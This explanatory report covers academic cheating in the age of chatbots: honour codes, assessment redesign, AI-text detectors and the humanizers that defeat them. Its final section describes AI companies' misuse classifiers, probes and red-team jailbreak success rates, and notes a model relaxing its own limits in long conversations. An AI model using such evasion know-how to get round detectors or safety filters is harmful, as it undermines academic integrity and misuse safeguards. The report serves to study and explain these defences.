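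If codes do reduce cheating, McCabe's 1999 survey suggests that they don't do it by raising the perceived chance of getting caught. Almost the same share of students rated that chance as low or very low at colleges with codes (49%) and without them (48%), even though 30% of students with a code said they would report someone they saw cheating on a major test, compared with 13% of the others. If codes work, it is more likely because they make students feel worse about cheating. Students at colleges with codes were also much less likely to have seen anyone cheat in a test (36% against 56%), and if people copy what they see around them, low rates of cheating could help prevent more of it.

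Comparing a college before and after it introduces an honour code gives better evidence, because the kind of students it admits is unlikely to change completely in a few years. Duke adopted a new honour code in autumn 2003. Between its surveys in 2000 and 2005, the share of students who admitted unauthorised collaboration fell from 45% to 29%, and the share who had got questions or answers from someone who had already taken the test fell from 24% to 8%. Duke's Academic Integrity Council found the results encouraging.

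However, cheating also fell at colleges without a code. As the table shows, the share of students there who got test questions or answers from others fell from 53% to 21%, nearly as large a proportional drop as Duke's. The drop in collaboration is better evidence for the code, since it was about a third at Duke and only a sixth at colleges without codes. But McCabe's two surveys covered different colleges, and only 31% of the students Duke invited in 2005 replied, so the difference may not be real.

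Princeton's code covers in-class exams but not take-home work. *In honor we trust?* (The Daily Princetonian, 2009) reported a survey of 417 undergraduates in which 4.6% admitted cheating in an in-class exam, while one in five had broken a professor's rules for a take-home assignment. Students' choice of college can't explain this gap, because the same students did both kinds of work. The setting might explain it, because a student working alone at home has more opportunity to cheat than one surrounded by classmates.

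### Lower stakes and more support

Students could also have less reason to cheat if each task counted for less or the work were easier to manage. In Bretag and colleagues' survey, the tasks that most students thought likely to lead to contract cheating were those with heavy weightings or short deadlines. Students who were dissatisfied with the teaching, or who spoke a language other than English at home, thought cheating more likely than other students did.

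The essay mills that Medway and colleagues approached accepted rush orders for a higher price, although some universities had believed that short deadlines would prevent cheating by leaving too little time to buy an essay. A chatbot doesn't charge extra for a rush order. Short deadlines also make it harder for students to do the work honestly.

These are again correlations with what students believed. Poor teaching may lead students to cheat, but students who cheat may also blame the teaching to justify it. Bretag argues that universities take fees from students who struggle with English without giving them enough support. If she is right, language classes should reduce cheating, but the survey did not test that. The closest thing to a trial of extra support is Dee and Jacob's online tutorial, which probably reduced plagiarism.

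Lowering the stakes can also make supervision harder. Suppose a lecturer replaces an exam worth 60% of the course with six tasks worth 10% each. Students gain less by cheating on any one task, but they have six chances instead of one. The lecturer must supervise all six or accept that some marks may be for work the students didn't do themselves.

### Rules about AI and the structure of the task

Most universities reacted to chatbots by writing rules about them. One common scheme uses traffic-light colours: red for assignments where students may not use AI, amber for those where they may use it in some ways, and green for those where they may use it freely. Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) argue in *Talk is cheap* that such schemes change little. They distinguish discursive changes, which consist only of instructions that students can ignore, from structural changes, which alter how students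 have to do the task. For example, telling students not to use a chatbot for their analysis is a discursive change, while having them do the analysis in class and then answer questions about it is a structural one.

*We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes* (Carrigan, 2026) sets out three assumptions that Corbin and colleagues find behind the discursive approach. The first is that students understand the rules, although a phrase such as "AI for editing only" leaves room for argument about where editing stops. The second is that students will obey the rules, even when breaking them would earn a better mark. The third is that the university can tell who obeyed. Corbin and colleagues call the result an "enforcement illusion". Drivers stop at a red light partly because a camera or a police officer might see them, but an assignment marked red has no similar enforcement.

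Corbin and colleagues based this argument on an analysis of the schemes that universities use. They did not test it by comparing students who had been given traffic-light rules with students who hadn't. Their last point also depends on AI-text detectors being too unreliable to enforce the rules. The small effect of Dench and Joyce's reminder email supports the argument. The honour-code surveys are evidence against it, since a pledge is also only words, but they are weak evidence because they are so open to selection effects.

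Carrigan, who ran a large postgraduate programme, thinks the thesis is overstated. If most students want to learn and follow the rules, telling them clearly what is allowed helps them do both. Clear rules can also start conversations about AI that may lead to shared norms, and they make it possible to define misconduct more precisely. Carrigan also objects that assessing how students work, as well as what they hand in, requires small classes and teachers who know their students. With large classes, universities have to use online platforms for this, and so lose much of the security they wanted.

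Carrigan and Corbin and colleagues may both be right, but about different students. Clear rules help students who would follow them anyway, while structural changes also constrain students who wouldn't. But an assignment that counts towards a degree has to work for both groups.

### Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney bases its whole assessment policy on this distinction. Since the second semester of 2025, every assessment that involves more than attendance has belonged to one of two "lanes", as the university's *Teaching and Learning Response to Artificial Intelligence* describes.

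| | Lane 1, secure | Lane 2, open |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Supervised, in person | Unsupervised |
| Use of AI | The examiner can ban, limit or allow it | Lecturers cannot prohibit it |
| Main purpose | Checking what students have learned | Helping students learn |
| Examples | Written and oral exams, observed clinical work | Essays, case studies, portfolios |

At the University of Sydney, students must acknowledge their use of AI in open tasks, but using it is no longer misconduct. The university's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* rejects traffic-light rules on AI use in these tasks because the university cannot enforce them or reliably detect who has used AI. It says that students who let AI do their open work will fail the secure assessments later.

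That is an incentive of the kind Becker described, since students gain less from handing the open work to a chatbot if they learn nothing from it. Whether it works depends on how the marks combine. Suppose open tasks are worth 60% of a course, a secure exam is worth 40%, and the pass mark is 50. A student whose chatbot scores 80% on the open tasks already has 48 marks and can pass the course by scoring 5% in the exam. If the student must also get at least half marks in the exam, the chatbot helps much less. A secure task that students must pass to pass the course is called a hurdle.

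Sydney has suggested that lecturers may want to give open tasks more weight because students put more work into them. The extra weight makes hurdles more important. Sydney also reports that some disciplines have considered grading only the secure tasks and marking the open ones pass or fail. That would remove most of the reward for having a chatbot do excellent work on open tasks, but it would also give honest students less reason to do them well.

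Even with a hurdle, a student with an essay due tomorrow may care more about that deadline than about an exam months away, as Baird and Clare's account of offenders would predict. Sydney recommends spreading secure tasks through the degree, perhaps with one at the end of each year, which would bring the consequences closer.

Sydney does not want to move all assessment into the secure lane. It calls secure assessment "expensive, intrusive, and inconvenient" and expects it to get harder as AI spreads to glasses and hearing aids. The university expects to take two or three years to fully align its degrees, starting with the final year of each course. Other universities are following, including Australia's University of New England, which planned a similar two-lane system for the first trimester of 2026, according to its *Assessment Architecture and TEQSA*.

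### How many secure tasks does a degree need?

TEQSA's 2025 guidance is similar to Sydney's approach. It calls detecting AI use with certainty "all but impossible" and tells universities to prioritise redesigning assessments over detection. Universities can allow AI, set tasks where using it doesn't affect what students have to demonstrate, or supervise students directly. TEQSA then describes three ways to organise these changes.

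1. Universities can plan assessment across the whole degree, with secure tasks at a few important points. This needs fewer secure tasks, but teachers have to coordinate closely, and it has rarely succeeded in degrees where students choose freely among many courses.
2. They can put at least one secure hurdle in every course. This is quicker to introduce and easier to explain to employers, but it relies on dozens of lecturers each running a secure task properly.
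3. They can combine the two, for example by planning the core of a degree together and securing the remaining courses one by one.

Holding oral exams only at important points in a degree would cost far less than holding one in every course. If a degree has 24 courses and each ends in a half-hour oral exam with two examiners, each paid $25 an hour, the exams would cost roughly $600 per student. Four such exams would cost about $100. Written exams would usually be cheaper, but the ratio would be similar.

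Fewer secure tasks also mean higher stakes for each one, and students in Bretag and colleagues' survey thought cheating was most likely in heavily weighted tasks. A university that saves money by testing students only four times may therefore give them more reason to cheat in those tests. Sydney suggests offering practice and multiple attempts for secure hurdles, which would ease the pressure, but each extra attempt also needs supervision.

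TEQSA, the University of Sydney, and Corbin and colleagues' *Talk is cheap* agree on most of this, but their views are not independent. Danny Liu of Sydney co-wrote the paper, set out the two-lane approach with a colleague in 2023 and was a core author of TEQSA's guidance. Phillip Dawson worked on both the paper and the guidance. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached the same conclusion.

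None of the three reports results showing that redesign reduced cheating. TEQSA asks universities what data they are collecting to check that their approach works, but reports none of its own. The case for redesign therefore rests mostly on reasoning. That reasoning is strong for supervised work where students can't access a chatbot, but much weaker for realistic tasks, which a chatbot or a hired writer can usually do.

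Counting misconduct cases would not settle whether Sydney's change reduced cheating, because Sydney stopped prohibiting AI in open tasks. Recorded cases could therefore fall even if students used chatbots exactly as before. It would be better to compare students' marks in secure tasks of equal difficulty before and after the change. If students mostly use AI to avoid learning, their marks should drop in secure tasks while staying high in open ones.

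## Can universities detect AI-written work?

AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a passage. The best detectors of 2026 almost never flag text that a person wrote unaided, and they catch nearly everything that a student pastes from a chatbot after a simple request. They are much weaker against disguised text, and they can't distinguish a chatbot's essay from a student's own essay that a chatbot has polished. Universities that redesign their assessments often do so because they believe that nobody can reliably recognise AI-written text, which was a fair view of the detectors of 2023.

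### A score with no source behind it

Curtis explains in *Detecting plagiarism of AI-generated text in student assessments* how AI detection differs from text matching. A chatbot writes new text for each user, and no public database holds it, so a detector has no source to link the essay to. Instead, the detector compares features of the writing with patterns in human and machine text and estimates whether AI wrote the essay.

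A disciplinary panel therefore can't compare the essay with its source, and an accused student can't point to a quotation mark that the software missed. Curtis also warns that a score of 80 or 90% does not mean an 80 or 90% chance that AI wrote the assignment. In his example, no one in a class of 100 used AI, but a detector with a 1% false-positive rate still gives one student a high score, even though the probability that this student cheated is zero.

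### How detectors work

The oldest method measures how predictable the words are. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. After "rising rents pushed poorer families out of the", it will rate "city" as likely and "parish" as unlikely. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the simplest detector of this kind, which runs a text through a language model and takes the average of the log probabilities:

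**average log-likelihood = (1/n) × [log p(word 1) + log p(word 2) + … + log p(word n)]**

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each word, given the words before it. Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so a high average suggests machine writing. Researchers often convert the average into perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. The perplexity is 10 if every word had a 1 in 10 chance, and 50 if every word had a 1 in 50 chance. Some detectors also measure "burstiness", or how much the predictability varies through the text.

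Plain prose written by people is also predictable, and newer chatbots don't always write what an older model would predict. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, tested two well-known predictability detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, on passages from US government agencies and on AI rewrites of them. For rewrites by 2026 models, the detectors scored the AI version as more suspicious than the original in fewer than 40% of pairs, which is worse than chance. The researchers had told the models to write in an exaggerated AI style, which makes the test unusual, although one might expect that style to be easier to detect.

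Trained classifiers learn from examples. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) built several in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. For each classifier, they paired 3,164 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT with AI rewrites and trained a small language model to tell the two apart. They then set the threshold so that the classifier would flag 1% of a separate set of human abstracts.

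Pangram, a commercial detector, also learns from human texts and closely matching AI ones. Its developers find human texts that the classifier mislabels as AI and train it further on those, a method called "hard-negative mining". Descriptions of its competitor GPTZero conflict. Epoch AI, a research group, writes that GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, while the peer-review paper describes it as a neural classifier trained on human and AI text.

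A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI company adds to text as its model writes it. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine how the vocabulary is split into two halves before each new word, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. A 400-word passage by a person would contain about 200 of them, give or take about 10. A passage with 260 would be six standard deviations above that, which almost never happens by chance.

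Watermarks have two advantages over the other methods. The examiner can calculate the false-positive rate in advance, and people who write plainly are at no extra risk of being falsely flagged. But a university depends on the AI company to insert the watermark and to share the key or a checking tool. Students can also choose a model without a watermark, including an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone run it on their own computer, or they can reword the text with another tool, which replaces many of the words that carry the watermark.

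### The detectors of 2023

Many lecturers formed their opinion of detectors from early results. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays by non-native speakers for TOEFL, an English-language exam. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that the detectors labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven got wrong had unusually low perplexity, probably because their writers used a smaller range of words.

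The detectors falsely flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT rewrote them to sound more like a native speaker's, so students could protect honest work by letting AI rewrite it. The detectors were also easy to evade. When the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite its own admissions essays in literary language, the highest detection rate fell from 100% to 13%.

More recent evidence is much better for non-native writers. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran current detectors on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. Half came from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT, so any flag in those cycles was almost certainly a mistake. GPTZero flagged at least one of the roughly five essays each applicant submitted for 0.8% of these applicants on average, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. The researchers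 found no sign of more false flags for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. With so few false flags, they could have missed a small difference, but a bias as large as the one reported in 2023 would have been obvious.

The original bias may also have come as much from the method and the language as from the writers being non-native. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of the English result. *Style as a Confound* (2026) adds that differences in subject matter, discipline or personal habit could explain some of the higher scores non-native writers receive.

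### Undisguised AI text

Vendors' scores are hard to compare because a 0.7 may mean different things on different detectors. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) therefore capped the share of human text a detector could flag (its false positive rate), adjusted each detector's threshold to stay within that cap, and counted the AI passages it missed. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, with matching passages from each of four AI models. In the table, RoBERTa is an old open-source classifier, and the ranges run from the AI model that was easiest to detect to the one that was hardest.

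| Detector | AI text missed, 0.5% cap | AI text missed, 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| RoBERTa | Over 99% | Over 99% |

GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, presumably because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1. To get the false-positive rate below 0.5%, the researchers had to set the threshold so high that GPTZero flagged nothing. It was therefore usable for a university that accepted a 1% false-positive rate but not for one that insisted on 0.5%.

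Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same passages that they used for testing, which slightly improves every detector's results, and none of the passages were student essays. The models they used are also out of date. Epoch AI ran a similar test in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving each detector at its default setting. The human text consisted of passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Each model wrote one set of passages from short requests such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and another from instructions to imitate a particular author's style, with five of that author's passages as examples.

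| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Short request, missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Style imitation, missed | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |
| Style imitation of scientists only, missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

A detector that makes no false flags among 495 passages could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 0.6%. In a larger test, Nakajima and Mizuno ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and it flagged one. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts. The best detectors' false-positive rate on unaided writing therefore seems to be well below 1%.

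Bought essays are so rare that most of a marker's suspicions would be wrong, but AI use is common enough that most of a good detector's flags could be correct. If 5% of essays were AI-written, and a detector caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, about 98 of every 100 flags would be correct.

People do worse than the software. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate how likely each of 100 essays was to be AI-written. They rated an AI essay as more suspicious than a human one about 70% of the time. The study used GPTZero's labels as the correct answers, so GPTZero's mistakes count against the officers, but it makes too few to explain why they did worse.

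The programme had made applicants sign a statement that they had not used generative AI, but had not checked their essays with a detector. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 56% of applicants. This supports Corbin and colleagues' view that unenforced rules have little effect.

### Disguised text

A student could copy Epoch AI's imitation method in minutes, at almost no cost, by giving a chatbot five old essays and asking for a sixth. But Pangram and GPTZero caught about nine in ten imitations, so a student who did this all year would very probably be flagged at some point. The two detectors did worse on scientific writing, where they missed about a quarter of the imitations, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Gemini wrote.

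Humanizers, tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing, can work much better. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) started with 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had Gemini 3 Flash refine each abstract and also write a new one from the article, then ran the results through a humanizer called Undetectable AI.

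| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original, 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| Original refined by AI | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| New abstract written by AI | 97% | 84–85% |
| AI versions after humanizing | 2–3% | 4% |

Other tests of humanizers had different results. When Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through StealthGPT in 2025, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on the genre and the model, but Pangram never missed more than 5%. Wang and colleagues used data from a public leaderboard that tests 11 commercial humanizers against seven commercial detectors every month. In October 2026, the detectors gave text from WriteHuman an average 96% probability of being human. Text from Undetectable AI, which had beaten both detectors in Karr and colleagues' test, got only 13%.

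The two tests of Undetectable AI used different source texts, detectors and possibly settings, so they don't contradict each other. They do show that humanizers don't always beat detectors. A student who buys a humanizer can't be sure it will work against the detector their university currently uses. But they can run the result through a publicly available detector before handing it in, and try another humanizer if the text is flagged.

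Humanizers can also damage the text. Wang and colleagues checked whether 11 humanizers preserved numbers, names and quotations. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these items in 35 to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to words in quotation marks, and many of those were sample phrases or rhetorical questions, where rewording does little harm. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11 to 58%. The sample was small, at 20 documents per tool, and AI systems rather than people validated the checking program.

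Students therefore have to compare every figure and quotation with the original, or they hand in essays with wrong dates and altered quotations. Checking uses up some of the time the chatbot saved. Students lose marks for these errors whether or not anyone suspects AI, but the errors are weak evidence of cheating because honest students also misquote.

### Polished text

Pangram flagged most of the refined abstracts in Karr and colleagues' test, even though a person had done the research and written the originals, and AI had only reworded them. Karr and colleagues conclude that a student who openly uses AI to improve their English is more likely to be punished than one who has a chatbot write everything and then humanizes it.

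That was true of the published abstracts the researchers tested, but they didn't test student essays and tried only one humanizer. The refining also went well beyond correcting grammar, because they told the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something. A student who only accepts spelling corrections would probably be flagged less often, though the study doesn't measure how much less.

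It is also debatable whether these flags are errors. AI did write much of the wording, and a university that bans such help would want to know. A university that allows it can't use the score to find misconduct, because work polished by AI and work written entirely by AI can both score highly. Flags on the recent originals are ambiguous in the same way. Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts from 2023–25 but 2% of those in chemistry. It flagged none from 2013–15 in any field, so much of the increase probably comes from theologians using AI. How much of that use broke any rule is unknown.

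### New models

A detector can also become less accurate when an AI company releases a new model. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite the same 4,000 abstracts. They trained classifiers on each company's earlier models and tested them on the next one. For 18 of the 20 models with a predecessor, the classifiers caught at least 85% of the rewrites, but they caught only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. These two models also differed most in vocabulary from their companies' earlier models.

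Training a classifier on the new model largely solved the problem, but the new classifier often failed on older models. The researchers then ran all 23 specialised classifiers and flagged any abstract that at least one picked out. This caught almost every rewrite, but it also flagged 12% of human abstracts, because the classifiers made mistakes on different abstracts. A single classifier trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

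Pangram's makers have evidently prioritized avoiding false accusations. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, the version that wrongly flagged one human abstract in 5,000 missed between 6.5% (for GPT-5) and 80% (for Muse-Glimmer) of AI rewrites of real abstracts. In an earlier test by Epoch AI, the same version caught every passage written from a short request. It may have done worse on the rewrites because they kept the content of the real abstracts and because they were scientific prose, which was also the hardest kind to detect in Epoch AI's test. Detection may therefore be less reliable for a laboratory report than for a history essay.

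Pangram retired that version on 30 September 2026, soon after the researchers finished testing it. A university that bought the software because of their results, or Epoch AI's, would now be using a version that neither group had tested.

### Why universities are dropping their tools

Several universities have stopped using detection software for different reasons, some of which have nothing to do with whether the software works. News reports tend to treat these decisions as a single trend.

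The University of Southampton's announcement, *Turnitin*, explains that the company planned new licence terms that would let it train AI services on student submissions. The university objected and is leaving Turnitin, but it is telling lecturers to use SafeAssign, another text-matching tool. Turnitin has postponed the change until at least September 2027. According to *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash* (Carrillo, 2026), the company says it has no plans to train generative AI on students' work, but may use anonymised submissions to improve its detection and assessment tools.

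Newcastle University gave a similar reason for leaving. Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) reports that University College London is phasing out a Turnitin product for submitting and marking work because of the proposed terms. In the United States, Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) notice cites legal advice about changed contract terms.

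Some South African universities are dropping AI detectors, mainly because of concerns about accuracy. Mashabane (2026), in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, reports that the University of Cape Town switched off its detector in October 2025 and Stellenbosch University stopped using Turnitin's detector at the end of that year. The University of the Free State planned to do the same in July 2026 but keep Turnitin's text matching. All three are putting more effort into redesigning assessments. North-West University still uses a detector as a first indicator, citing accuracy above 98% and a false-positive rate below 1%.

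*More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that the University of Westminster decided to leave Turnitin because it found several submission systems confusing for students, considered text matching "largely ineffective" against AI-written work, and worried about false positives from AI detectors.

Washington State University cancelled its detector in February 2026 and explained why in a memo, which Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) summarises. The software had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and the university estimated that it had wrongly flagged almost 1,500 of them. The university calculated this figure from an assumed false-positive rate of 1% rather than by counting mistakes. At the rate Nakajima and Mizuno found for Pangram, the figure would be about 30.

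Still, universities can't assume the lower rate applies to the detector they use. Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI, Karr and colleagues, and Nakajima and Mizuno all left out Turnitin's detector, which Stellenbosch and several American universities switched off. Pangram's good results therefore do not show that these universities were wrong to switch off Turnitin's.

### False accusations

Washington State's memo also reports that from 2023 to 2025, the university's hearing boards found the student "not responsible" in one of every three AI cases because they had no evidence besides the detector's score. Some of those students may have cheated, but the boards could not tell which, and any who had not cheated still went through a hearing.

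Curtis points out that even a failed accusation can be very stressful for an innocent student. Some students are penalized first and have to fight to get the penalty removed. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) describes a University of Houston-Downtown student who received an F for supposedly AI-generated work and then won on appeal. Running the detection software Pangram cost Jabarian and Imas about two cents a passage on average, so a university can easily flag more work than its staff can properly investigate.

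In Australia, a university has to show that misconduct is more likely than not, and Curtis advises that no detector score is enough on its own to bring an allegation. He wants investigators to look for evidence both for and against AI use, since someone who has just seen a high score will tend to notice evidence that supports it. The clearest signs he lists, none of which require a detector, are an admission by the student, an inability to answer questions about the essay, and accidentally pasted phrases such as "As a large language model".

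Invented references are another kind of evidence that anyone can check, by searching for the cited article. Ali's *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* reports that a Dubai court cited such references when it upheld a student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis. But they don't settle every case, because it is harder to prove that a student meant to deceive than to prove that the student used AI. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) reports that the Dutch Council of State cleared of fraud one student whose thesis contained AI hallucinations (content made up by a model), but did not clear two others.

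### Drafts as evidence

Students can also show how they wrote an essay. Google Docs, Microsoft 365 and Overleaf keep earlier versions of a document, and Curtis suggests that lecturers could require students to submit this history. Programs such as Cadmus, Inktrail, Turnitin Clarity and Grammarly Authorship typically also record when a student pastes in text, and save the work so often that a marker can replay the writing. Some log when the student worked and from which internet addresses, which may help to identify a hired writer as well as a chatbot. Karr and colleagues want any flag to be considered alongside drafts, a statement of how the student used AI, and the student's own explanation of the work.

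Drafting records are probably better at clearing honest students than at catching dishonest ones. Three weeks of false starts, deleted paragraphs and small corrections would take a lot of effort to fake, and a panel can follow them without understanding statistics. An essay that appears all at once looks suspicious, but an honest student may have written it in another program and pasted it in. A cheat can also type out a chatbot's essay from a phone, making a few changes. Curtis gives no error rates for drafting records, so they may not be more accurate than a good detector, but they do let the student and the panel look at the same evidence and argue about what it means.

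## How do AI companies detect and block misuse?

AI companies look for misuse during a conversation and sometimes again afterwards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its filters' error rates in some detail. It measured most of them itself and has an interest in good results, although outside testers have checked parts of the system.

### One request, several checks

If a user asks Claude to find a flaw in a company's web server and write a program to exploit it, five layers of defence can apply to the request.

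1. The model itself may decline, because its training taught it to turn down harmful requests.
2. A misuse classifier reads the request, along with everything else the model reads, such as files and search results.
3. A classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and can cut it off.
4. Automated systems and staff look back over the account's traffic for patterns that no single message reveals.
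5. The company can suspend the account, warn the intended victims or tell the authorities.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports tests of the model Claude Fable 5.1, measures the first layer separately. Testers switched off the production filters and sent harmful requests in 16 subject areas and seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 94.7% of them through the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, and to 99.5% on the Claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds its own standing instructions. It rarely refused harmless requests on the same subjects (0% through the API and 0.3% on the website).

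Anthropic graded these answers strictly, and many that failed had discouraged the harmful act but still gave practical detail related to it. However, each test was a single message, and someone who wants dangerous help can keep trying. Reviewers found that in longer conversations the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier. Separate classifiers are meant to catch misuse that the model fails to stop.

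### From a written list to a working filter

Anthropic described its first filters of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). It built them from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the filters should allow and what they should block.

1. Staff write the rules. One of Anthropic's examples allows help with college chemistry homework but forbids help with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the treaty that bans chemical weapons.
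2. A language model writes large numbers of example exchanges on both sides of the line.
3. Researchers vary the examples, so that some resemble the disguises they expect from attackers, and add many ordinary harmless exchanges.
4. They train a language model on the examples to score how likely an exchange is to break the rules. This model is usually smaller than the one it protects.
5. They choose a threshold, and the system blocks any exchange that scores above it.
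6. Testers attack the filter, and the researchers use what they learn to improve the training data.

A company can train a filter on generated examples without waiting for real misuse, and it can revise the rules and retrain when a new threat appears. But generated exchanges may not resemble what people really type. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training data closer to real traffic could improve the filters.

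Lowering the filter's threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work. In a hypothetical example, 100 of a million requests are harmful. At a high threshold, the filter catches 80 of them and blocks 500 harmless requests. At a lower one, it catches 98 but blocks 20,000 harmless requests, and the share of blocked requests that are harmful drops from 14% to 0.5%. A company might reasonably accept 19,500 more mistaken blocks to catch 18 more requests involving a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but could hardly justify them for phishing emails.

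Cunningham and colleagues set the false alarm rate first and chose their thresholds to match, much as Jabarian and Imas did for AI-text detectors. They let a classifier flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with a chatbot, and then measured how many attacks got through.

### A cheaper filter

Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. It also made the model 23.7% more expensive to run and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

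In the first of three changes, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can seem harmless without the question. Their version used more compute, since a larger classifier had to read every answer.

AI companies split the work into two stages. A classifier that takes little compute screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. If the first stage wrongly flags a harmless request, the company pays for a second check but the user notices nothing, so the first stage can be set to flag requests on weak evidence.

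The last change made the first stage almost free. As a language model produces each token (a word or part of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

**probability of harm = σ(W · activations + b)**

Here W is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds little computation. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token. Even a small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, would need about 8 billion.

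A probe that scores every token can easily raise false alarms, because one odd word may produce a high score. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, and the working system uses a running average. The training labels also described whole exchanges, while the probe has to score an answer before it is finished. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, so a probe trained to label every token in them as harmful would learn to flag ordinary openings. To avoid this, the researchers gave most weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, which also heavily penalised high scores on harmless exchanges.

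In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to try to make each version answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

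| System | Relative computing cost | Serious breaches | Test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system greatly reduces computing costs. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, so a company could afford to check every exchange.

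The improvement in security is less certain. One breach in 198,000 queries is a lower rate than 13 in 695,000, but if the two systems were equally strong, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 breaches in 993,000 queries, and chance would make them look that much better than the old one only about one time in twenty. But both calculations treat every query as a separate trial, and one tester may send thousands while working on a single idea. The testers' rewards and some of the questions also changed between versions. Still, in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, nobody in the paid programme got the final system to answer all eight questions in that much detail.

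Cunningham and colleagues also replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, excluding those by testers whose work was in the training data. Only about 1.4% succeeded against the probe alone, and fewer succeeded against the probe and classifier together. Replayed attacks can't adapt to a new filter, so these results probably overstate how well the filter would do against a determined attacker. Testers have found ways past such filters, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely immune to attack.

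### How many harmless requests does it refuse?

Anthropic says the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the original's, which was reported as 0.38% in 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design for their own comparison, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

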